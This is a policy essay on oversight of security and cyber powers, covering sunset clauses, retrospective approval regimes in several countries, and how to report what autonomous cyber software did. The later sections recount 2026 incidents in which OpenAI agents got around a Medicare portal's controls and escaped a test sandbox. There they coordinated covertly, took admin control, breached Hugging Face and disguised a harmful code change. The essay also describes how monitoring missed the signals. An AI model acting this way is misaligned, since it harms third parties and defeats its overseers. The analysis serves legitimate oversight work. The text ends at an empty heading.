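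The law lapsed when the government shut down that autumn. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026 in a stopgap funding bill, and negotiators left it out of the compromise defense act in December 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025). It lapsed again early in 2026 before Congress extended it to September 30, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Another stopgap then extended it to December 11. The Senate passed that bill by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Members were voting to keep the government open, so very little can be inferred from those votes about their views on CISA 2015.

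A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has broad support. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for one that would run to 2035. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He would have much less bargaining power if the law had been passed without an expiry date.

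The damage so far seems modest, judging by one person's view. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers. The dispute has also delayed an update that both he and industry groups want. The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A sunset ought to be a convenient occasion for such an update, but Congress has repeatedly changed the expiry date without updating the old definitions.

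In early December, party leaders were considering a single package of the defense bill and government funding, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that the funding talks centred on a stopgap into late March. The next shutdown deadline would then fall within days or weeks of the expiry of the Section 702 orders, and leaders would be tempted to bundle the two again.

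### The business-records power

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the business-records power behind the NSA's bulk telephone programme, had the longest run of renewals before it ended. Congress enacted it in 2001, set to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress renewed it in March 2006 with some new safeguards. Congress then extended it without changes for a year in 2010, for three months in February 2011 and for four years that May. Many members who voted in 2010 and 2011 did not know that the government was using the section to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk.

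Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The section next came up for renewal in 2015 and lapsed on June 1. The next day, the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32, after the House had passed it by 338 to 88. The act restored the power but ended bulk collection. The deadline forced Congress to vote, but Snowden's leak gave it information it had lacked in the earlier votes.

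The new expiry date was December 15, 2019, which Congress moved to March 15, 2020 in a stopgap funding bill. The House voted 278 to 136 for a renewal with changes on March 11. The Senate did not pass its own version until May, by 80 to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders called off their vote, and the bill died. Section 215 went back to a narrower version from before the Patriot Act, although investigators could still use the broader one in investigations begun before the lapse.

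Large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep the power, so it hardly lapsed because Congress had decided the country could do without it. The NSA had already abandoned the telephone programme, which probably made the lapse easier to tolerate.

### Routine renewal and accidental lapse

Critics of sunset clauses complain that legislatures renew powers out of habit and that they let useful laws lapse by accident. Research on temporary laws gives some support to both complaints, though nobody seems to have counted how often sunset clauses end security powers in particular.

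American states have the most experience with expiry dates. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, surveyed the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws for their own agencies. About a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws. Texas kept its system, in which a commission with its own staff studies each agency before the legislature votes. The legislature amends agencies much more often than it abolishes them. In several hundred reviews since the late 1970s, by the commission's count, it has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged roughly 50 others.

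Even in a well-run system, a politician can use an expiry date as leverage. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to keep the state medical board in existence, which forced a special session where he could pursue unrelated measures.

Reviews of security powers have been less thorough. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2012), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, concluded that sunset clauses had done little to prompt serious reconsideration of the powers. In one case, a parliamentary committee studied the security service's power to question and detain people and recommended renewing it for about five and a half years, but the government's bill renewed it for ten.

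Canada let two such powers expire. In February 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing preventive arrest and compelled testimony in terrorism cases. The authorities had hardly used either, so losing them made little difference, and Parliament brought both back in 2013.

A sunset may also make legislators more willing to grant a power. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking*, found that bills in one recent Congress were more likely to pass if they contained a sunset. A doubtful member can vote yes, expecting Congress to review the power in a few years. If renewal is routine, the sunset has helped to create a permanent power that legislators might otherwise have rejected.

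The better argument for expiry dates is that they get powers amended. The 2015 and 2024 renewals both tightened the rules, because supporters needed votes from people who wanted changes. A leaker had exposed serious problems in 2013, and government lawyers and a court exposed others in the years before 2024. When Congress lacked such information, as in 2011, it renewed the power unchanged. An expiry date is therefore probably not worth much without an independent review beforehand.

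### Cyber authority and the pace of AI

Neither the Pentagon's cyber authority in 10 U.S.C. 394 nor the 48-hour notice rule in section 395 has an expiry date, so the Pentagon can keep conducting cyber operations without Congress voting to renew its authority.

Congress could add a sunset to section 394, though a president might claim much of the same authority under the Constitution. Adding one to section 395 would be a mistake, because a lapse would end the duty to report the operations without stopping them.

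If Congress did want the authority to expire, it would have to choose a term, and recent progress in AI makes the usual terms look long. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours in METR's later measurements, roughly a 200-fold increase in 35 months. The multiple is approximate because METR adjusted its method between the two figures, which lowered the results of recent models by up to 20 percent. The measure also does not directly assess performance in military operations.

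The three-year renewal of Section 702 that the House passed would last about as long as that whole increase took. If Congress had authorised autonomous cyber operations for three years in March 2023, it would have been judging software that could manage tasks of a few minutes. By the end of the term, the same permission would have covered software that could often finish work that takes a skilled person more than a day. At that average pace, the length of tasks that software can manage would grow roughly 40-fold even during a two-year term.

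Shorter terms alone would not fix this. In 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by ten days and by six weeks, without a new review either time. If Congress voted every six months, an inspector general who needs 545 days to report on one generation of software could not review the next in time to inform each vote.

Congress could instead make the permission expire whenever the software changes substantially, so that approval of one system would not pass automatically to its successor. If the Pentagon decided what counts as a substantial change, it could keep the power by calling each new version a minor update. Even a well-drafted rule would affect only operations after the permission expired.

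## Approval sought after the act

Retrospective approval, unlike an expiry date, lets an outside body rule on an urgent act after an official has begun or finished it. If the body refuses approval, it can usually stop any part of the act that is still under way, and in some countries it can also take away what the official gained.

Taking away the results of an operation matters most when the operation is short, because an official who expects to lose them has a reason to hesitate even before an hour-long operation. The clearest examples come from surveillance law, where a judge can keep the information collected out of court or order the agency to destroy it.

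### Seven days in the United States

The US government normally needs an order from the surveillance court before it wiretaps someone inside the country for foreign intelligence. Section 1805 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of order*, makes an exception for emergencies. The Attorney General may authorise the surveillance if he reasonably determines that the emergency leaves no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. He or a designee must tell a judge when he authorises it, and he must file a full application as soon as practicable and within seven days.

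Unless the judge approves, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge denies the application or when the seven days run out, whichever comes first. If the judge does not issue an order approving the surveillance, the government may not use the results as evidence or disclose them in any proceeding before a court, an agency or a legislative committee. Federal officers may not use or disclose information about a "United States person" (mainly a citizen or permanent resident) in any other way without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

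These restrictions apply automatically, even if the wiretap lasted only an hour, which makes the rule much stronger than a notice. But officials may still use what they learned about a foreigner in intelligence work outside formal proceedings, and the emergency rule does not require them to destroy it. The Attorney General, who authorised the wiretap, also checks whether the government is obeying the restrictions.

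Another rule in the same section is stricter about keeping information. If a foreigner under lawful surveillance abroad turns up in the United States, an intelligence agency may continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours when a gap would put someone's life or safety at risk. If no court order follows, the agency may not keep what it collected in those hours, again with an exception for threats to life.

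Congress has lengthened the emergency deadline twice, from 24 hours in the original 1978 law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The extra time probably produces better applications, but it also lets a wiretap run for a week on the Attorney General's authorization alone.

### Three working days in Britain

In Britain a minister usually issues an interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the minister issue a warrant without prior approval if the need is urgent. The minister must then inform a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to decide whether to approve the warrant.

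Counting in working days can lengthen the period. If a minister issued an urgent warrant on the Thursday before Easter, the commissioner would have until the following Thursday. From March 2020 the government temporarily moved the deadline from the third working day to the ninth because of the pandemic. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office defended the change as proportionate in its publication *Coronavirus Act 2020*, which gave the normal life of an urgent warrant as five working days.

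The commissioner reviews whether the warrant was necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court would apply when reviewing a government decision. If the commissioner refuses approval, the warrant ends automatically and the minister cannot renew it. The Act lets the minister ask the head of the commissioners to overturn a refusal for an ordinary warrant, but not for an urgent one.

The agency must then stop its work as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner may order the agency to destroy the material or may limit how the agency uses or keeps it, and the minister can ask for a review of that part of the decision. The commissioner has more control than a judge has under the American rule, because the order can cover information about anyone, including foreigners. But the commissioner has to choose to impose the order, whereas the American restrictions apply automatically after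 a refusal.

The Act also protects the people who carried out the warrant. Whatever they did before the refusal stays lawful, and so does anything they could not practicably stop afterwards. This is fair to an officer who relied on a minister's signature. The agency loses its material after a refusal, but no one is exposed to punishment for having acted.

The part of the Act on *Equipment interference*, the British term for hacking a device to obtain information, has the same three-day rule.

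### Australia's power to disrupt data

Australian police can use a similar procedure to disrupt data as well as collect it, so their law is the closest of the three to cyber operations. In 2021 Parliament created data disruption warrants, which let the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission add, copy, change or delete data to prevent serious crimes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Australia Passes Identify and Disrupt Bill* noted that an official review of intelligence law, led by Dennis Richardson, had advised against giving police specific cyber disruption powers.

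The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Surveillance Devices Act 2004*, as amended to January 2026, allows an officer investigating a relevant offence to ask a senior colleague for an emergency authorisation, by telephone if necessary. The officer must reasonably suspect an imminent risk of serious violence to a person or substantial damage to property, and must think disruption is immediately necessary. There must be no alternative likely to work as well, and no practicable way to apply for a warrant.

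The senior colleague must consider what the disruption would do to people who are using the computer lawfully. The Act also attaches two conditions to every such authorisation:

- police may damage data only if this is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the risk;
- police may not cause anyone a permanent loss of money, digital currency or "property (other than data)".

The senior colleague must apply to a judge or a designated tribunal member for approval within 48 hours of giving the authorisation, with an affidavit setting out the grounds. The judge can decline to consider the application until the police supply the information the judge requires. To approve the authorisation, the judge must find that there were reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of violence or damage, that disruption "may have helped" to reduce it, and that applying for a warrant was not practicable. This is a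 fairly low standard, although the judge must also consider what other methods the police could have used.

If the judge refuses, he or she may order the disruption to stop. If the police lacked sufficient grounds when they acted but have them now, the judge may instead issue a warrant for future disruption. Unlike the British commissioner, the judge has no deadline for deciding, since the 48-hour limit applies only to the application. The emergency rules do not say that the authorisation lapses on refusal, so the judge has to order an end to it.

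The judge can tell the police how to handle any information they obtained but cannot order them to destroy it. The ban may exist to preserve evidence, but it rules out the main remedy available in Britain, even though this law allows more intrusive acts.

### The 2025 review

The 2021 law has had one thorough evaluation, published in September 2025 by Jake Blight, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM). The INSLM can see all relevant material, whatever its classification, and can compel people to answer questions. According to InnovationAus' *Hacking powers handed out without safeguard, review finds*, Blight found the powers "extraordinary and invasive" but effective, including in cases where other powers would have failed. He was much less satisfied with the main safeguard, the system for issuing warrants. He thought it had never been fit for purpose, because it derived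 from a process designed over a century ago for searching property.

He made 21 recommendations. The Australian Government (2025) agreed to four, agreed to two in part and "noted" the other 15, meaning it would consider them later in a wider reform of surveillance law. One of the 15 would let judges order police to destroy information from an emergency operation and take emergency powers away from the Criminal Intelligence Commission. Richardson's review had already recommended that judges be able to invalidate emergency authorisations and order the information destroyed.

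The count slightly overstates the government's agreement with Blight. The government agreed that the police should keep data disruption warrants, but it only noted the conditions on which he had supported this. He wanted retired judges to decide applications with help from technical advisers and public interest monitors. He also wanted police to have a legal duty to disclose facts that hurt their case, and someone independent to choose the judge for each application. The government replied that he had identified no evidence of a lack of candour by either agency. It also cited his own point that an independent body for so few warrants would be hard to maintain.

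Blight's conditions matter a good deal for emergency approvals. To decide whether wiping part of a server was proportionate, a judge needs to know what else was on it, and the police may be the only people present who know. Without an adviser, the judge may have to rely on the police's account of the operation.

The emergency power to disrupt data was due to expire on September 4, 2026, five years after it began. In its response, the Australian Government promised to postpone the expiry while it considered Blight's conditions, so the police did not have to accept better safeguards to keep the power.

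### The Dutch and Japanese laws

The Netherlands has tried a different way to make approval keep up with hackers. Its intelligence services ordinarily need permission from a minister and then from an independent board before they hack a target. But foreign hacking groups change servers often, and the services complained that by the time they had approval for one server, the group using it had moved to another.

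A temporary act, in force for four years from July 2024, loosens the rules for investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes. The services can follow a known attacker to a new server without seeking fresh approval from the board. The board also no longer assesses the technical risks of a hack in advance, such as the chance of crashing a system. A separate oversight committee, which previously could only report and recommend, now supervises these operations while they run. It can order the services to stop and to destroy data, and the government can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

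The Dutch arrangement avoids the gap of two to seven days in which the other systems leave an emergency operation unchecked. The committee can intervene on the same day something goes wrong, if its staff can see and understand the operation. But the act mainly concerns intelligence hacking operations that last for weeks or months, and a committee cannot supervise a nine-minute operation while it is running.

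Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, deals more directly with disruption. It lets specially designated police officers, and in serious cases the armed forces, enter and neutralise servers used for attacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from a new independent commission, but if there is no time to get it, they may act first and must notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission can then make recommendations, but it apparently cannot annul the act or order a remedy. The procedure for urgent cases is therefore closer to the American 48-hour notice than to retrospective approval, although the notice goes to a specialist body. The law takes effect in stages through 2027, so there is little experience to judge it by.

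| Regime | Who decides | Deadline | Power to stop | Remedy | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency surveillance | Surveillance court judge | Application within 7 days | Surveillance ends on refusal | Automatic limits on using the information | None |
| UK urgent warrants | Judicial commissioner | Decision by the third working day | Warrant ends on refusal | Commissioner may order destruction or limit use | None |
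| Australian emergency data disruption | Judge or tribunal member | Application within 48 hours | Judge may order an end | Judge may direct how police handle information, but not order its destruction | September 4, 2026, with a promised extension |
| Dutch temporary cyber act | Oversight committee | None, since oversight is continuous | Committee can order an end | Committee can order destruction | July 2028 |
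| Japanese urgent neutralisation | Nobody; the commission receives a notice | Promptly afterwards | Apparently none | Recommendations | None |

### How often judges refuse

The American surveillance court rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012, which critics often cite as proof that it is a rubber stamp. But in 2013 Judge Walton, who had restricted the NSA's telephone programme in 2009, told senators that the court had also been counting changes to applications. From July to September 2013, 24.4 percent of the matters the government submitted were substantively changed after the court asked questions or took action.

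The correction rate is the better measure of the court's influence, since government lawyers would rather narrow a request than lose it. But both figures cover all applications, and emergency applications may well differ, because nobody can narrow surveillance that has already happened. A judge who has doubts must either refuse, and so tell the Attorney General that he was wrong in a crisis, or approve and hope officials do better next time. Most judges will probably give officials the benefit of the doubt, particularly if the danger was real and the surveillance found something.

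### What a refusal can undo

Suppose Australian police learn on a Friday evening that a gang will use a rented server in Sydney to lock a hospital's computers at midnight. At 10 p.m. a senior officer gives authorisation by telephone for a disruption. Police change the server's settings so that it cannot send commands to the hospital, and they keep a copy of the old settings. They must apply for approval by 10 p.m. on Sunday.

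On Monday the judge refuses approval because the police could have obtained a warrant by telephone on Friday night. The hospital has fixed its systems by then, so the judge orders the disruption to stop. The police restore the old settings in a few minutes. A florist whose website shared the server has lost a weekend's orders, and the Act does not expressly require the police to restore anything. Still, the refusal has ended the intrusion, and almost everyone is in the same position as before it began.

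Suppose the police had instead wiped the server, which also held a physiotherapy clinic's only copy of its patient records. When the judge refuses approval on Monday, there is no disruption left to stop. The judge can tell the police what to do with any files they copied but cannot restore the rest. The loss may have been lawful, because the ban on permanent losses excludes data and the police could argue that wiping the server was proportionate to the danger.

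The same refusal, given on the same day for the same reason, nearly repaired one operation but did nothing for the other. For an irreversible act, the best available remedy is probably money. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's text includes a section on compensation for loss or injury, and a government that had to pay the clinic would at least have a reason to prefer changing the settings to wiping the system. But compensation works badly for secret operations, because people who don't know who damaged their systems cannot claim it.

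Judges also find it harder to undo the gain from an unlawful disruption than from an unlawful wiretap. The government holds what it gained from a wiretap, so a judge can take it away. When police disable a gang's server, the gain is that the server no longer works, and a judge could remove it only by ordering the police to repair the gang's equipment. A judge is unlikely to order that, and a government would not want to explain it. Retrospective approval therefore loses much of its deterrent effect in the cases where the target is least sympathetic.

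Reversing an operation's technical effect may also not reverse its political effect. If a military command blocks a foreign army's server on Friday and the foreign government retaliates on Saturday, unblocking the server on Monday will not undo the retaliation. When the foreign government responds, it cannot know that a judge will later order the block removed. Deeks warns that autonomous tools could escalate low-level exchanges in cyberspace into uses of force, and a review that starts two days later would come too late to stop that escalation.

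### Who acts first

The American, British and Australian emergency rules still require a person, though not a judge, to make the first decision. The US Attorney General must determine that an emergency exists, a British minister or official must consider the need urgent, and an Australian officer must suspect a danger and persuade a senior colleague. Even a quick telephone call takes a minute or two, and none of these rules was written for software that detects an attack and responds before anyone could make one.

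Such software may be close to use. Deeks cites reports that the National Security Agency developed, or at least sought, a system that would detect malicious traffic, stop it and start a counterattack by itself. She also describes Tutelage, a defensive tool that inspected three million packets of data per second on an unclassified Pentagon system. At that rate it would inspect about 518 billion packets in the 48 hours that Australian police have to apply for approval. If a similar tool disrupted another computer in response to one packet in a billion, its operators would have to send the judge about 518 applications every two days, each with its own affidavit.

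No court could examine 518 emergencies one at a time. The operators would ask the judge to review them together, and the judge would end up deciding whether the software's rule was reasonable after the software had already applied it in every case.

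## Reporting and reconstructing what autonomous software did

To judge a rule that software has already applied hundreds of times, a court or committee needs an account of what the software did. Someone at the command has to notice that the software acted, tell the court or committee, and work out what happened and why. Each of these tasks is harder when the software is fast.

### What Deeks expected

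Deeks predicted most of the difficulties in 2020, beginning with a lack of information. Legislators may not know that an autonomous system exists, because an appropriations law need not describe every weapon it pays for. If they do know, they may not understand its risks well enough to ask useful questions, and some officials may not understand them either. She points to the NSA's telephone-records programme. When the government declassified documents in 2013 about the programme's violations, the Director of National Intelligence partly blamed "a lack of a shared understanding" inside the agency of how its own systems worked.

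Deeks's second concern was consultation with Congress. She worries more about tools that can reach outside a government's own networks and do substantial harm, because once a military has deployed one, nobody has time to consult Congress about any particular use of it. Tools that only block attacks inside those networks concern her less, since most constitutions let the executive repel an attack.

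The speed also creates a legal problem under section 1642, which authorises action against campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Software that hits back would first have to identify the attacker. Deeks notes that another country could imitate one of those four to provoke an American response against that country. The Pentagon's notice to Congress might then name the wrong country.

The actions of autonomous software are also harder to reconstruct than physical military operations. Investigators can study radar tracks or examine a mine on a tanker's hull, and reporters can travel to a war zone and talk to soldiers. An exchange between two programs leaves only technical records, which someone must piece together and explain to legislators. Investigators often have no clear explanation of why a system built on machine learning took one action over another.

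Deeks thinks a 48-hour notice is helpful because it alerts some members of Congress to situations that might lead to conflict, even though a confrontation could escalate before the notice arrives. She also suggests that software might be easier to audit than human decision-makers if legislatures required it to be more transparent.

### What militaries use now

On October 12, 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that all work by the Army's AI agents currently had a "human in the loop", meaning that people still check it (MeriTalk, 2026). An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Eubank's command began building agents in April for a handful of jobs and now uses them to run, defend and attack networks. The human check may not last for every task. Eubank said that his staff watch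 the agents' work and decide, daily and weekly, what to let them do on their own.

The Army was also about to award the first contracts in Project Griffin, which aims to build software that detects intruders on Army networks and acts against them within limits that people set. Jamison (2026) reported in *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations* that Cyber Command had requested $138 million for its main AI programme in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million, partly to respond to threats at machine speed.

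In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) looked for defensive government systems that choose their own targets and actions, and found none among those that governments have disclosed. They concluded that in every system they located, the software raises an alert and an analyst decides what to do.

This is only weak evidence about secret systems, and one of the paper's examples is doubtful. The paper places the NSA's Turbine system in this group, but a newspaper report that Deeks cites described Turbine as able to manage "potentially millions of implants" for spying and "active attack". The paper also classifies eleven past operations, including Stuxnet, as autonomous, so the absence it reports applies to defensive systems rather than all state software.

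The best public evidence on reporting delays therefore comes from a company. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' systems in at least two incidents that outsiders can trace in some detail. Section 395 didn't apply to either, and a military command would presumably watch a planned operation more closely than OpenAI watched these agents. The incidents are therefore more informative about software doing something its operator did not plan than about planned operations.

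### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got around the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

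Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to trace what happened after the breach. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government.

Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

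Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He had a point, but the notice then took nine days to get from an inbox to his office, and a strict deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened that delay.

The low rating was probably right. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. But Services Australia could not rely on OpenAI's account alone, so its staff went through their own logs to check that the agent had done only what the email described.

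### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep the models off the internet. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents working on the test found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 hundreds of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

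Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signals or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board around May 26, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

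A second alert, on July 5, led OpenAI to discover that agents had gained administrator control of a shared server. It took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, although other staff had already seen them. OpenAI's own managers lacked the kind of information that Deeks expected legislators to lack.

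Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

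On July 19, another OpenAI alert pointed to different activity inside the company's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

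| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | June 19, Australian time | July 11–13 |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | By August 12 | July 20 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | September 10 | July 20 |
| Someone cuts off access | September 15 | July 13 |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly once it understood what had happened, so nearly all the delay came from detection. In the Medicare case, detection and notification were both slow.

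Neither company could easily have solved the Hugging Face case alone. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know who was responsible, while OpenAI had alerts about its agents but didn't know they had attacked anyone. A military command that attacks a foreign network in secret can't compare records with the target, so investigators would usually have evidence from only one side.

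### What counts as one operation?

Section 395 requires notice after a sensitive military cyber operation, and was probably written for operations that a commander plans, orders and finishes. The Hugging Face attack is hard to count as one or more such operations. The daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions, by Dubach's count. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also used an account on a storage platform and an application on a cloud service, both belonging to other people.

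Suppose a military command's software did the same to a foreign ministry. The Secretary of Defense would have to send Congress up to 17,613 notices if each action counted as an operation, up to 700 if each agent's work did, about three if operations were counted by the owner of the affected systems, and one if everything done under a single order counted as one operation.

Counting each action separately would overwhelm the committees with paperwork. The Secretary might also owe no notice of an attack that was plainly dangerous as a whole, because most steps in an intrusion are minor, such as listing the files on a machine, and an official could rate nearly every one as low risk. Counting everything under one order together avoids this problem, but if the 48 hours start only when the operation ends, they may never start for software with a standing order to defend a network.

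A more sensible unit would be everything the software does to one owner's systems under one order, with the first notice due when the software first affects those systems. The Pentagon could adopt this rule in its own section 395 procedures without waiting for Congress. The rule would still depend on the command knowing whose systems the software had entered.

### Who rates the risk?

Whether an operation requires 48-hour notice depends on risk ratings, most of which are forecasts about that particular operation. Planners can estimate the chance of retaliation if they know which country the operation will hit. If the software picks the target after deployment, they can only rate the system as a whole. Rating it by the worst case would make almost every use reportable, while rating it by the typical case might make none reportable.

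The software could instead rate each action before taking it. That would be fast enough, but a program that misreads a situation may misjudge both the action and its risk. METR had a related problem when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the attack. The model, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had proposed a harmful change to private Hugging Face code with an innocuous description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second run of the model suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change.

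A person could do the rating afterwards, knowing what happened, but people can also underestimate a risk despite good evidence. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using a shared server as a message board and a route through the network, and the on-call staff still let the test continue.

The most useful part of section 395 for autonomous software is therefore probably the measure of collateral effects that actually "result", because it doesn't depend on a forecast, although someone must find out what the effects were.

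### When does the clock start?

An operator can report an operation only if it knows that its system acted. Section 395 has no rule for an operator who does not know, and its 48-hour deadline runs from the operation even if the operator discovers it later.

Under a rule like that, OpenAI's deadline for the Hugging Face attack would have passed on July 15, five days before it made the connection. The deadline for the Medicare breach would have passed on June 21, when nobody at the company appears to have known about it. An operator can't meet a deadline for an event it hasn't noticed. It might still monitor its software better to avoid missing one, but only if lateness were penalized, and section 395 has no penalty.

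Starting the clock at discovery would be fairer. OpenAI would have easily met a 48-hour deadline for Hugging Face and missed the one for Medicare, where it was most clearly at fault, by almost four weeks. But this rule rewards an operator for not looking. It also doesn't settle whose knowledge counts as discovery. A team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in May, the on-call staff investigated related activity in June, and the company connected its agents to Hugging Face only in July.

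An operator can also delay discovery by treating an incident as still under investigation. One of the Australian emails cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Presumably the company decides when an incident is ready.

It would be better to start the time limit for reporting when anyone responsible for the system has reasonable grounds to suspect an unauthorised act, and to require regular searches of past activity. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching past activity, but it began that search only after the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company.

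### Acts before correction

A simple formula shows how much each delay matters when software keeps repeating a mistake:

**acts before correction = rate × (detection + notice + review + change)**

The rate is how often the software acts. Detection is the time until the operator realises something is wrong, and notice is the further time until the overseer hears of it. Review lasts until someone decides what to correct, and change lasts until the correction takes effect.

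At one act per second, software can perform 172,800 acts in the 48 hours that section 395 allows for notice, even if the other three steps take no time. The Hugging Face attack was slower on average, with 17,613 recorded actions over more than four days, or roughly one every 20 seconds and about 8,000 in 48 hours. Still, OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a notice sent at the 48-hour limit would have arrived long after the attack had become serious.

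The formula also shows when a faster notice would help. Suppose that a command's software acts once a second and the command detects a fault after an hour. The command notifies Congress 48 hours later. An inspector general then takes 251 days to report, as long as the Signal review took after the senators' request, and engineers take two more days to correct the software. By then the software has acted about 22 million times. Cutting the notice period from 48 hours to one hour would reduce that total by less than 1 percent.

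In the Medicare case, detection and notice together took 83 days. A 48-hour deadline that started at discovery would have cut this to 56 days, still leaving nearly two months in which nobody outside the company could have responded.

These totals are upper limits on the number of acts a delay allows, and they don't measure harm. One act that wipes a hospital's records can matter more than a million that scan for open connections. The formula also assumes that the software keeps running until the last step is complete. If the operator stops it at detection, the notice and review can take months without allowing any further acts.

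### How long it took to stop

Stopping a system that runs in many places also takes time. On July 20 OpenAI halted the test behind the attack and blocked it from running again. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models that had done most of the damage. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family after staff found it still in use. A military command might also need several days to find every copy of a tool it has spread across many networks.

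The Australian government had less control. It could take its own portal offline, but it couldn't order OpenAI to pause a model. Its main responses were a taskforce to review how agencies handle such incidents and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency.

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter deadlines. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. The system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Software acting once a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour, about 2 percent of what it could take in 48 hours.

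OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. A faster alarm might also not have been enough, because the people who received the June alert could have stopped the test and chose not to. OpenAI now expects staff to pause when in doubt, which addresses that decision more directly, provided they do so even when a pause would interrupt expensive work.

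### What the reviewers could rebuild

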